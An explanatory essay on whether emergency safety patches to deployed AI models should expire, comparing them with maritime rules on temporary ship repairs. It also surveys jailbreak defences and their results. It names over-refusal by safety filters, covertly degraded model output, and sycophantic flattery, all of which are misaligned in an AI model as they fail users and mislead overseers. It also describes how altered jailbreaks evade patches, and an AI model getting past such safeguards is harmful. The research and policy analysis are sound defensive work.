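# Should emergency safety patches to deployed AI models expire? The comparison with temporary repairs at sea

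## Emergency safety patches and the argument for making them expire

An emergency patch is a quick change that a developer makes to an AI system already in public use, to stop a newly discovered harmful behaviour. It might be a new rule in the model's standing instructions, a filter that blocks certain answers, or a limit on what some customers can do. The developer usually leaves the underlying model unchanged, because retraining it takes far longer than blocking the harmful behaviour. The remaining questions are whether the patch should have an end date and whether the developer should be obliged to deliver a proper fix by then.

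For centuries, crews have used jury rigs, temporary repairs made at sea with what is on board, to get damaged ships to a yard for proper repair. The 1805 Club's *The Readers’ Dictionary of Sailing Ship Terminology* (2024) defines a jury rig as any "incomplete and unsatisfactory rig", most often an emergency one, and has entries for the jury mast, usually a large spare spar, and the jury rudder. Classification societies, which survey and certify ships, enforce limits on sailing with such a repair. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect. A ship under jury rig is heading to port, while a patched model keeps serving customers with the patch in place and gets no closer to a repair as time passes.

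### What a developer can change, and how fast

A chatbot is made up of several systems, some of which the developer can change in an evening and others only over months.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it generates its answers. Training sets them in two stages. Pre-training on a huge body of text takes months and supplies most of what the model knows. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, including which requests it refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this second stage. It trains the base model on examples of ideal responses, has it answer prompts, scores the answers for correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model, in about a year. A fix to the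 weights therefore takes weeks or months, and sometimes it has to wait for the next model.

Only a change to the weights alters what the model is inclined to do on its own, but it is also the hardest change to target precisely. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have led the model to flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. Developers can use more targeted methods, such as training a model to resist known attacks or trying to suppress a dangerous piece of knowledge ("unlearning"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates the first as effective yet still beatable and warns that the second can be fragile and can affect unrelated abilities. Restoring an earlier version is quicker, and OpenAI put the previous GPT-4o back in service in around 24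 hours. This works when the older version lacks the fault, but it loses whatever the newer one did better.

The system prompt is the developer's standing text instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. A developer can rewrite it within hours. OpenAI's staff concluded on a Sunday that the new GPT-4o was misbehaving, and they changed its system prompt that night, before the rollback began. The weakness of a prompt rule is that it leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an example. A badly tuned reward had given the company's models a habit of mentioning goblins, and GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause. So they added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt that GPT-5.5 receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company also published a command that removes the instruction, for users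 who wanted the model to keep mentioning goblins.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Much of their work concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, separates universal jailbreaks, where the same added text unlocks many kinds of forbidden request, from those that work on only one or a few prompts. A new classifier takes weeks to prepare. After a US government order led Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, the company had one ready in about two and a half weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases.

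The drawback was more false positives, meaning harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. Some of these are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are probably innocent, so that dangerous ones are less likely to get through. The results can look silly. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off the safeguards but got a normal answer within days. That change also shows how much faster a developer can adjust the filtering than retrain a model. Filters can also be more precise. The tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) used classifiers set to refuse only 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. But even a precise classifier leaves the model's abilities intact, and a jailbreak that gets past the classifier can still reach them.

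A developer can make false positives less disruptive with a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it routed flagged requests to its older Claude Opus 4.8 and reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. Users of its apps see a notice when the model switches, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains. Business customers who connect through the programming interface must set up fallbacks themselves. Because a fallback is ordinary routing, a developer can presumably change it within hours once a classifier exists to trigger it, but it does nothing about requests the classifier misses.

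Account limits restrict the customer rather than the request. A developer can suspend a user, cap usage, or reserve a model for vetted organisations, and can do any of these within hours. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Some account limits now also depend on the model's weights. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model so that the company can make its refusals stricter for users flagged as high risk. Account limits cannot catch people who hide their purpose, for instance by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that bans can also hinder useful safety research.

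Last comes full withdrawal, which a developer can carry out the same day and which ends the good uses along with the bad.

All of this assumes that the developer still runs the model. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a company has released a model's weights for anyone to download, users can modify and run the model beyond the company's control. An emergency patch to such a model reaches only the people who choose to install it.

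### An early catalogue of emergency responses

In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to list the tools a developer could use when a deployed model turned out to be dangerous, some of which AI companies already used. They borrowed their approach from incident response in cybersecurity and arrived at five categories.

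| Category | Examples | Where it mostly acts |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocking certain users; admitting only an approved list | Accounts |
| Access frequency limits | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users | Accounts |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filtering outputs; shortening the text the model can handle at once; training away a dangerous skill | Classifiers, settings, weights |
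| Use case restrictions | Banning high-stakes applications; cutting off tools such as web browsing | Terms of use, settings |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model; powering it off; deleting it | The whole system |

The third category is awkward for anyone interested in expiry because it groups output filters, which a developer can add quickly, with retraining, which is slow and might be what would allow the developer to remove the filter. Three years later, the think tank CNAS distinguished the two kinds of fix in a range of responses to a jailbreak that runs from patching it, through "systemic safeguard corrections" and identity checks, to cutting off public access.

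O'Brien and colleagues expected restrictions to end. In one of their invented scenarios, a company caps the number of prompts per hour after criminals misuse its model, and lifts the cap several months later, once it has identified the culprits and put other controls in place. In another, a company withdraws its model, trains its defences against the new attack, tests the result and restores service. In both cases, the company lifts the restrictions when it is satisfied that the danger has passed. Outsiders may help to certify the result in the second scenario, but neither scenario sets a deadline for lifting the restrictions.

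### Five premises

Those scenarios lack an expiry condition, which is a date, an event or a measured result after which a developer may no longer rely on an emergency patch without a new decision. The condition could be "until 1 March" or "until the next model ships". Meanwhile, the developer would have to produce a permanent fix that passes its normal release tests and lets it remove the patch without the problem returning. Some of the methods for checking this already exist. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure that they no longer worked.

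The argument for such a rule rests on five premises.

1. *An emergency patch is worse than a replacement that the developer could build.* GPT-6 Astra is encouraging here. OpenAI reports that new training methods made it much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, while it also handled unsafe requests better and needlessly refused fewer harmless ones. Tightening a filter normally buys more of one at the expense of the other. Against this, a model that needs no patches may be impossible to build. Anthropic thinks that full robustness to jailbreaks probably is, and CNAS gives the reason: a model learns from examples where to draw the line between answering and refusing, and a line learned that way is never exact. A shipyard can restore a mast to its old strength. Retraining may only produce a model with different holes, which would need patches of its own.

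2. *Left alone, the patch tends to stay.* Once a patch holds, the emergency is over and the staff who might replace it have a new model to release. Yet developers have a commercial motive to clear patches away, because false positives annoy paying customers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a block on most biology and chemistry requests, "for the time being" and with no end date. It updated the biology classifier on 6 August 2026, two months later. How much that counts for is arguable, since the company still advised professional biologists against using the model.

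3. *Someone can write an expiry rule whose lapse does not do more harm than the patch.* Lapse is what happens when an expiry condition is met and no replacement is ready. Taken literally, "expiry" would mean that the patch comes off and the jailbreak works again, which is absurd. The other simple reading is that the model goes offline until the developer has a proper fix. That is safer against misuse, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries the sudden loss of a model could cost lives or serious money. A workable rule has to find something between the two.

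4. *Such rules do get temporary fixes replaced.* A deadline gives engineers a reason to finish, but it cannot make training go faster. Had OpenAI set a date for removing its goblin instruction, the date could easily have fallen while the corrected model was still months away, and the natural response would have been to renew the instruction. After two or three renewals the date means very little.

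5. *Somebody can hold the developer to the rule.* That person would first have to know that the patch exists. Fable 5 launched with safeguards against people using it to develop rival AI models, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's own statement that these "will not be visible to the user". Instead of blocking a request, they would make the model less effective, by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal computation or adjusting a small part of its weights. After complaints the company apologised and made them visible, as Fortune (2026) reported. The critics had something to complain about because Anthropic had disclosed the practice in writing. A developer that said nothing would leave its users to guess whether the model was hobbled or just bad at the task, and an inspector would have no patch to put a date on.

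## What ships with temporary repairs are allowed to do

A crew in mid-ocean can plug a hole without waiting for approval and do the paperwork afterwards. In its *Guidelines for the Survey of Repairs* (2003), addressed to governments, the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, asks crews to record emergency repairs in the ship's log. The record then goes to the flag state, the country whose flag the ship flies, or to a classification society acting for it, and surveyors use it to decide what else to inspect. The owner must also report the damage. In *Onboard Repairs*, an advice note from the liability insurer West P&I, Kisil (2026) tells owners to notify their classification society at once of any damage to the hull structure, its watertightness, the propulsion or the steering.

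### From the damage to a deadline

Most of the rules on what happens next come from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), which writes common requirements for its members. *Hull Classification Surveys* (2018), known as UR Z7, is the main IACS text for hulls, and it normally requires serious damage to be repaired permanently on the spot. If a surveyor finds steel that has corroded past the allowable limit and has cracked or buckled, and judges that this will weaken the hull or let in water, the owner must make a "prompt and thorough repair". IACS defines this as a permanent repair completed during the survey to the surveyor's satisfaction. Such a repair leaves nothing outstanding, so the surveyor need not impose a condition of class, which is a requirement to carry out a named repair or survey by a set date for the ship to keep its certification.

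Surveyors can make exceptions to this in two situations. If the port has no adequate repair facilities, they may let the ship go directly to a place that does, perhaps after the owner has unloaded the cargo or made a temporary repair good enough for that voyage. If the damage is isolated and local and doesn't affect the ship's structural integrity, they may accept a temporary repair that keeps the water out and impose a condition of class with a time limit. A common temporary repair is the doubler, a steel plate welded over the damaged area. Kisil warns that societies allow doublers only in limited cases and that owners must replace them with permanent repairs.

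A badly damaged ship may make one voyage, to the repair yard, while a lightly damaged one may keep carrying cargo until its repair deadline. An AI model that stays on sale behind a new filter is more like the lightly damaged ship, which also keeps earning money with the temporary repair in place. The comparison therefore holds even though a patched model is not heading for any port. But surveyors offer these terms only when the damage is isolated and local and the structure is sound, and a universal jailbreak is hard to describe as isolated or local.

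IACS's procedure for imposing and clearing conditions of class, PR 35, requires surveyors to impose a condition for every temporary repair. Türk Loydu's *TL-Procedural Requirements* (2024) reproduces the procedure for the Turkish society's surveyors. The surveyor must put the condition in writing, with a time limit, and give it to the ship's master or the owner's representatives. It must also appear on the class certificate, an attachment to it, or the ship's survey record. The wording must identify the items for repair in enough detail for whoever later inspects the work, quite possibly a different surveyor. A condition can also restrict where the ship sails or how it operates in the meantime.

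Some classification societies used to call these requirements "recommendations", which sounds optional. IACS's *Technical Background (TB) documents for PRs issued after 1 July 2009* (2024) records the 2019 decision to use only the term "condition of class". shipinspection.eu's *What Is a Condition of Class* gives the typical example of an indented plate in the ship's shell, "now temporarily repaired", which the owner must have "satisfactorily dealt with" by the next dry-docking. The condition shows the date.

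The owner needs another survey to clear the condition of class. The surveyor has to report the compartment, the part of the structure, the method and extent of the repair, and the tests. If the owner has done only part of the work, the surveyor also has to list the rest. Until the condition is cleared, it counts against the ship commercially too. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, has a performance standard that counts each ship's conditions of class every quarter and gives a ship 100 if it has none and zero if it has one.

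### Certificates for a few weeks

Besides class, a ship needs statutory certificates, which show that it meets the international conventions on safety and pollution. Flag states issue them, often through the same societies that assign class. IACS's *Duties of Surveyors under Statutory Conventions and Codes* (2019) recommends that if a defect is serious enough to justify detaining the ship and the owner cannot fix it in that port, the surveyor should withhold or withdraw the full-term certificate. The surveyor then issues a conditional one, valid only long enough for the ship to reach the port where it will be repaired. For a minor defect, the surveyor may set a due date instead. A ship can also lose its full-term certificate because of several less serious defects together. IACS leaves the final decision on severity to the surveyor's professional judgment.

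The Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore's *Issuance of Dispensation by Recognised Organisations (ROs)*, a circular of 24 November 2025, authorises eight classification societies to issue short-term certificates of up to two months to ships with malfunctioning equipment. Its annexes set rules for each item of equipment, down to the rev counter on a lifeboat engine, much as airlines do for aircraft. A ship may sail with one of its two radars out of order, for example, but the societies may not issue a certificate if both have failed. Before issuing a certificate, the society must be satisfied with the master's risk assessment. It must also verify the repair before the ship gets its full-term certificate back.

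If the owner needs more than two months, the society has to consult the government. It also has to tell the government when one ship holds two or more of these dispensations at once, presumably because each is granted on the assumption that the rest of the ship is working. The same concern would reasonably apply to an AI model running behind a dozen patches. Societies may not use the scheme for faults that a port inspector has found, so an owner can benefit from it only by reporting a fault before an inspector finds it.

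### When the date passes

Under IACS's *Procedure for Suspension and Reinstatement or Withdrawal of Class* (PR 1C, 2019), a ship's class becomes subject to a suspension procedure if the owner has not dealt with a condition of class by its due date and the society has not agreed to postpone that date. The society confirms any suspension in writing to the owner and the flag state. For ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, the letter must state that certain statutory certificates also become invalid.

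After six months of suspension, the society withdraws class. It can allow longer if the ship is not trading, for example because the owner has laid it up or a surveyor is already working on its reinstatement. An owner who makes the repair gets class back once the society has verified the work, but the ship still counts as out of class for the time between suspension and reinstatement.

IACS has tried to make it harder for owners to find a more lenient classification society. When an owner asks a second society to class a ship alongside the existing one, the second may accept the ship only if it has no overdue conditions, according to the procedures that Türk Loydu reproduces. If two societies already share the work on a ship and one suspends the ship's class for technical reasons, that society must tell the other within five working days. The other must then also suspend the ship's class,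 unless it can document that the suspension is incorrect.

IACS sets stricter limits on extending a ship's major five-yearly survey than on postponing a condition of class. It allows a survey extension only in exceptional circumstances, such as a lack of dry docks, repair facilities or spare parts, and normally caps it at three months. A surveyor must first board the ship, carry out an annual survey, re-examine the ship's conditions of class and complete as much of the five-yearly survey as practicable. For an overdue condition of class, PR 1C requires only that it be "postponed by agreement". It sets no maximum period, lists no acceptable reasons and requires no inspection. IACS's *COVID-19* guidance confirms that individual societies decide case by case whether to keep class certificates valid.

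Under the common procedure, a classification society could keep extending the deadline on the same doubler for years, though individual societies may have stricter rules. For AI patches, it would be better to copy the terms for the five-yearly survey, which give the owner more time only after a fresh inspection and only up to a fixed limit.

### What a suspended ship loses

An owner who misses a deadline set by the society can lose hull insurance, which covers damage to the ship itself, even if the society never suspends the ship. Bundock, in *Institute Voyage Clauses Hulls 1995*, sets out a standard wording that requires the owner to comply with the society's seaworthiness requirements by the dates it sets. If the owner misses one, the insurers' liability ends from the date of the breach, unless they have agreed otherwise in writing.

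Suspension of class also ends a ship's insurance cover. The DIFC Courts (2024), in Dubai, quoted a hull policy that terminated automatically when class was suspended. Cefor's *Clause 4*, a comparison from the Nordic marine insurers' association, describes the same rule in the Nordic terms, with an exception if the insurer explicitly consents to continue cover. If class is suspended mid-voyage, English clauses continue the cover until the ship reaches the next port, and Nordic clauses until it reaches the nearest safe port, as the insurers instruct.

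Liability insurance, which pays the claims of cargo owners and others whom the ship harms, also depends on following the society's rules. West P&I's *Onboard Repairs* (2017) describes an owner who repaired part of a ship's structure without telling the society about the damage or the repair. The substandard work led to cargo damage and a substantial claim, and it was then unclear whether the insurance still applied. The note does not report the outcome, but the risk of losing cover is itself a reason for owners not to hide repairs.

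Governments also inspect foreign ships in their ports, which IMO's *Port State Control* calls a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. Inspectors start with the certificates, so a ship whose certificates have lapsed along with its class fails the first check, and the inspectors can delay or detain it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also lets a state restrict an unseaworthy ship that threatens the marine environment to a single trip to the nearest appropriate repair yard.

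Article 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/16/EC* (2009), in the version in force at the end of 2020, lets a detained ship sail to a repair yard under agreed conditions. If the ship does not go there, the authorities alert every other member state, and all EU ports must refuse it entry until its owner proves that the ship fully complies with the conventions.

### The permission ends and the repair stays

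All of these penalties restrict the ship's freedom to trade. When the due date passes, the owner loses class, and probably insurance and certificates, but the doubler stays on the hull and keeps the water out. PR 1C contains no instruction to remove anything, and nobody would want to remove the doubler, since the damage is still underneath.

The case for expiring AI patches depends on the distinction between removing a repair and ending the permission to operate with it. If the maritime rule carries over, the filter keeps running after its deadline, but the developer loses permission to keep offering the model on the same terms. Expiry would therefore not make the old jailbreak work again.

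Customers might still suddenly lose a model they depend on, but the maritime rules are gentler than the word "suspension" suggests. A surveyor can restrict what the ship does before the deadline, the insurers wait until it reaches port, and six months normally pass between suspension and withdrawal. If a ship misses a survey because of circumstances beyond the owner's control, under PR 1C the society may let it sail, still in class, to unload its cargo and then continue empty to a port where surveyors can complete the survey.

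These steps work because a ship has somewhere safe to stop. Once it is in port and empty, most of the danger has gone, and the loss falls mainly on its owner and the people waiting for its next cargo. A widely used AI model has no equivalent state. The developer can restrict it or send some requests to an older model, but either step takes something away from people who are using it.

### Ships that no port would take

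Everything described so far depends on a damaged ship being able to reach a repair yard, which is not always possible. At the end of December 2000, the tanker *Castor*, carrying nearly 30,000 tonnes of petrol, developed a large crack across its deck in the western Mediterranean. One country after another refused it shelter. Salvors towed it around for more than a month before they could transfer its cargo at sea to other ships.

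In November 2002 the hull of the tanker *Prestige* failed in a storm off north-west Spain with 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil on board. The Spanish authorities ordered the ship away from the coast. Six days after the first damage it broke in two and sank, and oil fouled the coasts of Spain and France. Critics of the decision argued that salvors could have pumped off much of the oil if the ship had been brought into sheltered water.

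Neither tanker was trading on a temporary repair with a due date, so neither case is direct evidence against PR 35. But they show that permission to sail to a yard is of little use if every coastal state may turn the ship away. Each government understandably refused, because letting the ship in would have brought the danger to its own shore. But a ship that everyone refuses stays at sea, where the damage can get worse and repair is hardest.

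In December 2003 the IMO adopted guidelines on places of refuge. The guidelines recommend that a coastal state weigh the risk of admitting a damaged ship against the risk of leaving it at sea, and give shelter whenever reasonably possible, but they do not oblige it to admit the ship. The EU had already required its members to draw up plans for places of refuge a few months before the *Prestige* sank, and in 2009 it required each of them to designate an authority that could decide independently whether to admit a ship. EU members, by contrast, must admit a ship when that authority considers this the best way to protect life or the environment, and they may not refuse it merely because it lacks an insurance certificate.

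The EU's port ban has a similar exception. Under Directive 2009/16/EC, a port may admit a banned ship for overriding safety reasons, to reduce the risk of pollution or to have its defects fixed, provided that adequate measures for safe entry are in place. The later rules helped by making somebody responsible for the decision and by ensuring that missing paperwork did not settle it, but they did not guarantee a berth. After a fire in the Atlantic in July 2012, the container ship *MSC Flaminia* took about eight weeks to reach a German port, including time spent waiting for permission to enter.

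An AI model could be in a similar position if its patch reached its deadline and no known training method could remove the fault. Withdrawing the model would not bring a repair closer, and some users might move to a model with weaker safeguards. An expiry rule would need to give someone the authority to compare those risks and let the patched model continue, under limits, when withdrawal would be worse.

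### What the maritime rule depends on

- An outside surveyor. The owner pays the classification society, which is an obvious weakness, but the surveyor decides whether a temporary repair will do, sets the date and inspects the permanent one. AI companies already use outside testers, though few of those testers could stop a model from being sold.
- A known standard of repair. Surveyors can measure the thickness of the steel. IACS classes corrosion as "substantial" once it has used up more than 75% of the allowable margin, which tells an owner how close the plate is to needing replacement. AI developers have no agreed figure for how resistant to jailbreaks a model must be.
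- A yard that can do the work. IACS accepts a lack of repair facilities as grounds for extending a survey deadline, which is reasonable when a dock will be free in a few weeks. For a fault that nobody knows how to train away, the same excuse could last indefinitely.
- A costly penalty. Insurers, flag states and port inspectors all rely on class, so an owner who talks one of them round still has to deal with the others.

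## How emergency patches are made and what they stop

Researchers judge a patch by its attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that still obtain the forbidden output, and by its false positives, the harmless requests it wrongly blocks. Both figures depend on which attacks and harmless requests the testers chose. A patch that stops nearly every copy of a known jailbreak can do much worse against altered versions, and how much worse depends on the kind of patch. The main kinds, roughly from fastest to slowest to make, are a rule in the system prompt, a blocklist or text pattern, a retrained safety classifier, and a short learned addition to the model's input.

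### One example and a thousand variants

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), by a team partly at Anthropic, introduced the method of building a patch from a handful of examples. Attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release, so the team proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and quickly block each one, along with its close variants.

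The developer starts with a jailbreak that worked. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes variants that use the same strategy to ask for other forbidden things. In the experiments, it wrote about 1,000 variants per strategy. Some variants are useless because the model fails to reproduce the strategy. The developer then mixes the variants with ordinary requests and uses the mixture to build and check the patch.

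Peng and colleagues tried this on six attack strategies, using as few as one successful example of each. They attacked GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all protected by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier that checks incoming requests. They measured how often new attacks of the same kind succeeded, and how often altered versions did, which kept the strategy but changed details such as the wording or encoding. They tested text patterns, added prompt text and a retrained classifier in the same way, so the results are comparable.

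### Prompt rules

A prompt rule needs no training. Somebody writes a sentence or two, checks that the model now refuses the reported jailbreak and still answers ordinary questions, and adds the text to the system prompt.

How well this works depends on the model's existing safety training. In *SoK*, a comparison of jailbreak defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) added a general safety reminder to the system prompts of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B and ran 13 kinds of attack against each. On a simple average across the attacks, the reminder cut their success by about 91% on Llama but only 31% on Mistral. For seven of the 13 attacks on Mistral, it cut success by less than a fifth. The researchers say this is probably because Mistral had weaker safety training for the reminder to reinforce.

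A general reminder is less precise than a rule written for one jailbreak, and Peng and colleagues tested something closer to such a rule. A language model wrote a short addition to the user's message and revised it for up to five rounds, until it stopped the known attack without making the target model refuse a harmless request. With only the original examples, this worked better than both the text patterns and the retrained classifier. Adding the variants barely improved the prompt text, but it improved the classifier so much that the classifier became the better defense. Prompt text therefore looks like a good choice for the first few hours, when a developer has one reported jailbreak and little else.

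Prompt rules seem to do little harm in ordinary use. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the reminder hardly changed the models' accuracy on maths and logic problems. But maths problems seldom resemble dangerous requests, so these results are weak evidence of how often the models would wrongly refuse a chemistry student's questions.

These tests all involve attackers. A prompt rule can more easily stop a bad habit such as GPT-5.5's goblins, because hardly any users try to get around the rule.

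### Blocklists and text patterns

A blocklist is a list of forbidden words or phrases. A regular expression is a template, which is more flexible because it matches any text of a certain form, such as a particular phrase followed by a number. In *Rapid Response*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made up to five attempts to write a template for each example and each variant. The team kept a template only if it matched its attack and none of a fixed set of harmless prompts. The patch blocked any request that matched one of these templates.

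With one example of each strategy, the templates cut attack success more than 15-fold on attacks of the same kind, but they lost much more of their effectiveness on altered attacks than the retrained classifier did. This is probably because a template matches exact characters, so replacing a phrase with a synonym can defeat it without changing what the request means. A retrained classifier uses a language model's representation of the whole request, and it can learn from thousands of variants which features remain when the wording changes. Matching exact characters can't fully explain the drop, though, because a simpler statistical classifier that used a small model's numerical summary of each prompt also became much less effective on altered attacks.

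Text matching works very well when the forbidden output is a fixed piece of text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract planted secrets and revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Knowing exactly which secrets to look for presumably helped, but nobody could list every way to explain how to make a nerve agent.

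Each new template adds a risk of blocking harmless requests. Every method in *Rapid Response* raised the refusal rate on such requests, by a margin the team considered acceptable. Checking templates against known harmless prompts helps, but it catches mistakes only on the prompts included in the check.

### Retrained classifiers

When Xu and colleagues put Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf classifier, in front of Llama 3 8B, it stopped some kinds of attack completely and had no effect on others. Retraining the classifier on the attack in question was the most effective method that Peng and colleagues tested.

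The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 for one pass on between 5,000 and 6,000 attack prompts, nearly all machine-written variants, and an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted the blocking threshold so that the system refused the same share of requests as before. With one real example of each attack strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold on attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold on altered ones.

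Suppose a jailbreak and its altered version each get a forbidden answer in 40% of attempts. Cutting the original's success rate 240-fold leaves fewer than two successes per 1,000 attempts, while cutting the altered version's rate 15-fold leaves about 27. One success in 37 tries might discourage somebody who types each attempt by hand, but a script can make 37 attempts very quickly unless the developer also limits or suspends the account.

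Including the variants in retraining cut the share of attacks the classifier let through from about 12% to about 1.3%, averaged over the original and altered kinds. The retrained classifier also caused the smallest increase in refusals of harmless requests.

With this method, the developer can respond only after somebody has broken the model. Peng and colleagues think it suits harms that build up over many exchanges, but may be inadequate on its own where a single answer could do great damage. They prepared the altered attacks in advance, so nobody in the experiment studied the patched system to look for a way past it. They warn that attackers who learn how a developer builds its patches may be able to design attacks that evade the patches.

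Updating a classifier can take very little training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model that its developers retrained after each new wave of attacks. The model reached its best detection rate after a median of two update steps, although one wave took 38. On the more complex attacks, it learned more slowly and often levelled off at a lower detection rate. If Anthropic's training was anywhere near as quick, most of the two and a half weeks before Fable 5's new classifier was ready presumably went on other work, such as collecting examples and checking for false positives.

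Some operators now automate the routine. The system in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) runs behind a deployed guard model and monitors traffic for new forms of jailbreak and new categories of harmful request. It produces an updated guard each time it confirms one.

### Learned prefixes

A language model turns each token, or piece of text, into a list of numbers before processing it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a "safety policy patch" that places 50 extra lists of numbers in front of the user's text. These "virtual tokens" need not correspond to real words. Training adjusts their values to make the model behave more safily and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. For Llama 2 7B, the patch consists of about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, and takes up less than 5 megabytes.

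To train a prefix, the developer needs a safer model to imitate. The objective is

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{M'}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{M}(\cdot\mid[P;x])\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the deployed model, $M'$ is the safer one, $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, and $[P;x]$ is the same prompt with the prefix $P$ in front. The symbol $\pi$ stands for the probability a model assigns to each possible next token. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The developer looks for the prefix that brings the deployed model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to those of the safer model.

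Developers often can't see the safer model's probabilities, for instance when they can use it only through another company's interface. Arif and colleagues therefore approximate the objective in two stages that need only the safer model's answers. The first is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the prefix to make the deployed model more likely to reproduce those answers token by token.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a safe one from the safer model, $y_w$, and an unsafe one from the deployed model, $y_l$. The team discards pairs in which the two answers are about equally safe, or in which even the better answer is unsafe. Training then minimises

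$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta r)\big],\qquad r=\log\frac{\pi_{M^{+}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{M}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{M^{+}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{M}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $M^{+}$ is the model with the prefix, $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The quantity $r$ is positive when the prefix has raised the probability of the safe answer by more than that of the unsafe one, and the loss shrinks as $r$ grows. Both stages are necessary. On a test of toxic language, the first alone left the model fluent but still toxic, and the second alone reduced the toxicity but spoiled the prose.

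All this took about 1.7 hours of processor time for Llama 2 7B, compared with an estimated 96 hours for retraining the model itself. A prefix takes longer to make than a prompt rule mainly because the developer must first find a suitable model to imitate and collect the pairs. The safer model can come from a different family, which helps a developer whose own models all share the fault.

Arif and colleagues ran the harmful-request test on small open models that they had first retrained to be too compliant. The table shows the percentage of 320 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

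| Model | No patch | Plain safety instruction | Learned prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 |

The plain instruction helped somewhat with direct requests but not with jailbreaks. The team tried three jailbreak methods on a sample of 100 forbidden behaviours. All three worked every time on the unpatched model and on the model with the instruction, but never on the model with the prefix. The instruction also did little to reduce toxic language. Llama 2 gave at least one toxic answer in 25 tries to 99% of difficult prompts without a patch, 83% with the instruction and 12.5% with a prefix trained to reduce toxicity.

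The scores of zero are somewhat suspect because a model that refused everything would also get them, and Arif and colleagues give no refusal rate on harmless requests. For all three models in the table, the fluency scores of the patched model and the safer model are identical to four decimal places, which would make sense if both were giving much the same stock refusals. The results for the toxicity prefix are more reassuring. With it, two Llama models scored almost the same as before on a test of general knowledge, though Aya 23, a multilingual model, fell from 49% to 44%.

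A real emergency would also be harder to fix than the problem in this experiment. The test models had lost much of their general tendency to refuse, and the prefix had to restore it. A commercial model already refuses the plain request, so the developer has to fix a less obvious weakness in a much larger system that people use for long conversations and complicated tasks. Most of the tests used fixed prompts. One jailbreak method revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, but it had only five queries for each behaviour, so the tests don't show how the prefix would fare against somebody who worked on it for weeks. The team leaves stronger adaptive attacks as an open question and regards the prefix as a bridge between major releases.

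Adding more patches of this kind can undo the earlier ones. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix against toxic language, then against gender bias, then against harmful requests. The share of prompts that drew toxic answers rose from 43% after the first round of training to 85% after the last. Stacking separate prefixes gave 93%, and averaging them gave 99%, almost the same as having no patch. A developer who works this way would have to retest every old fix after adding a new one.

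### Classifiers against attackers who adapt

Anthropic pays outsiders to attack its classifiers. It trained the first version, published in January 2025, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

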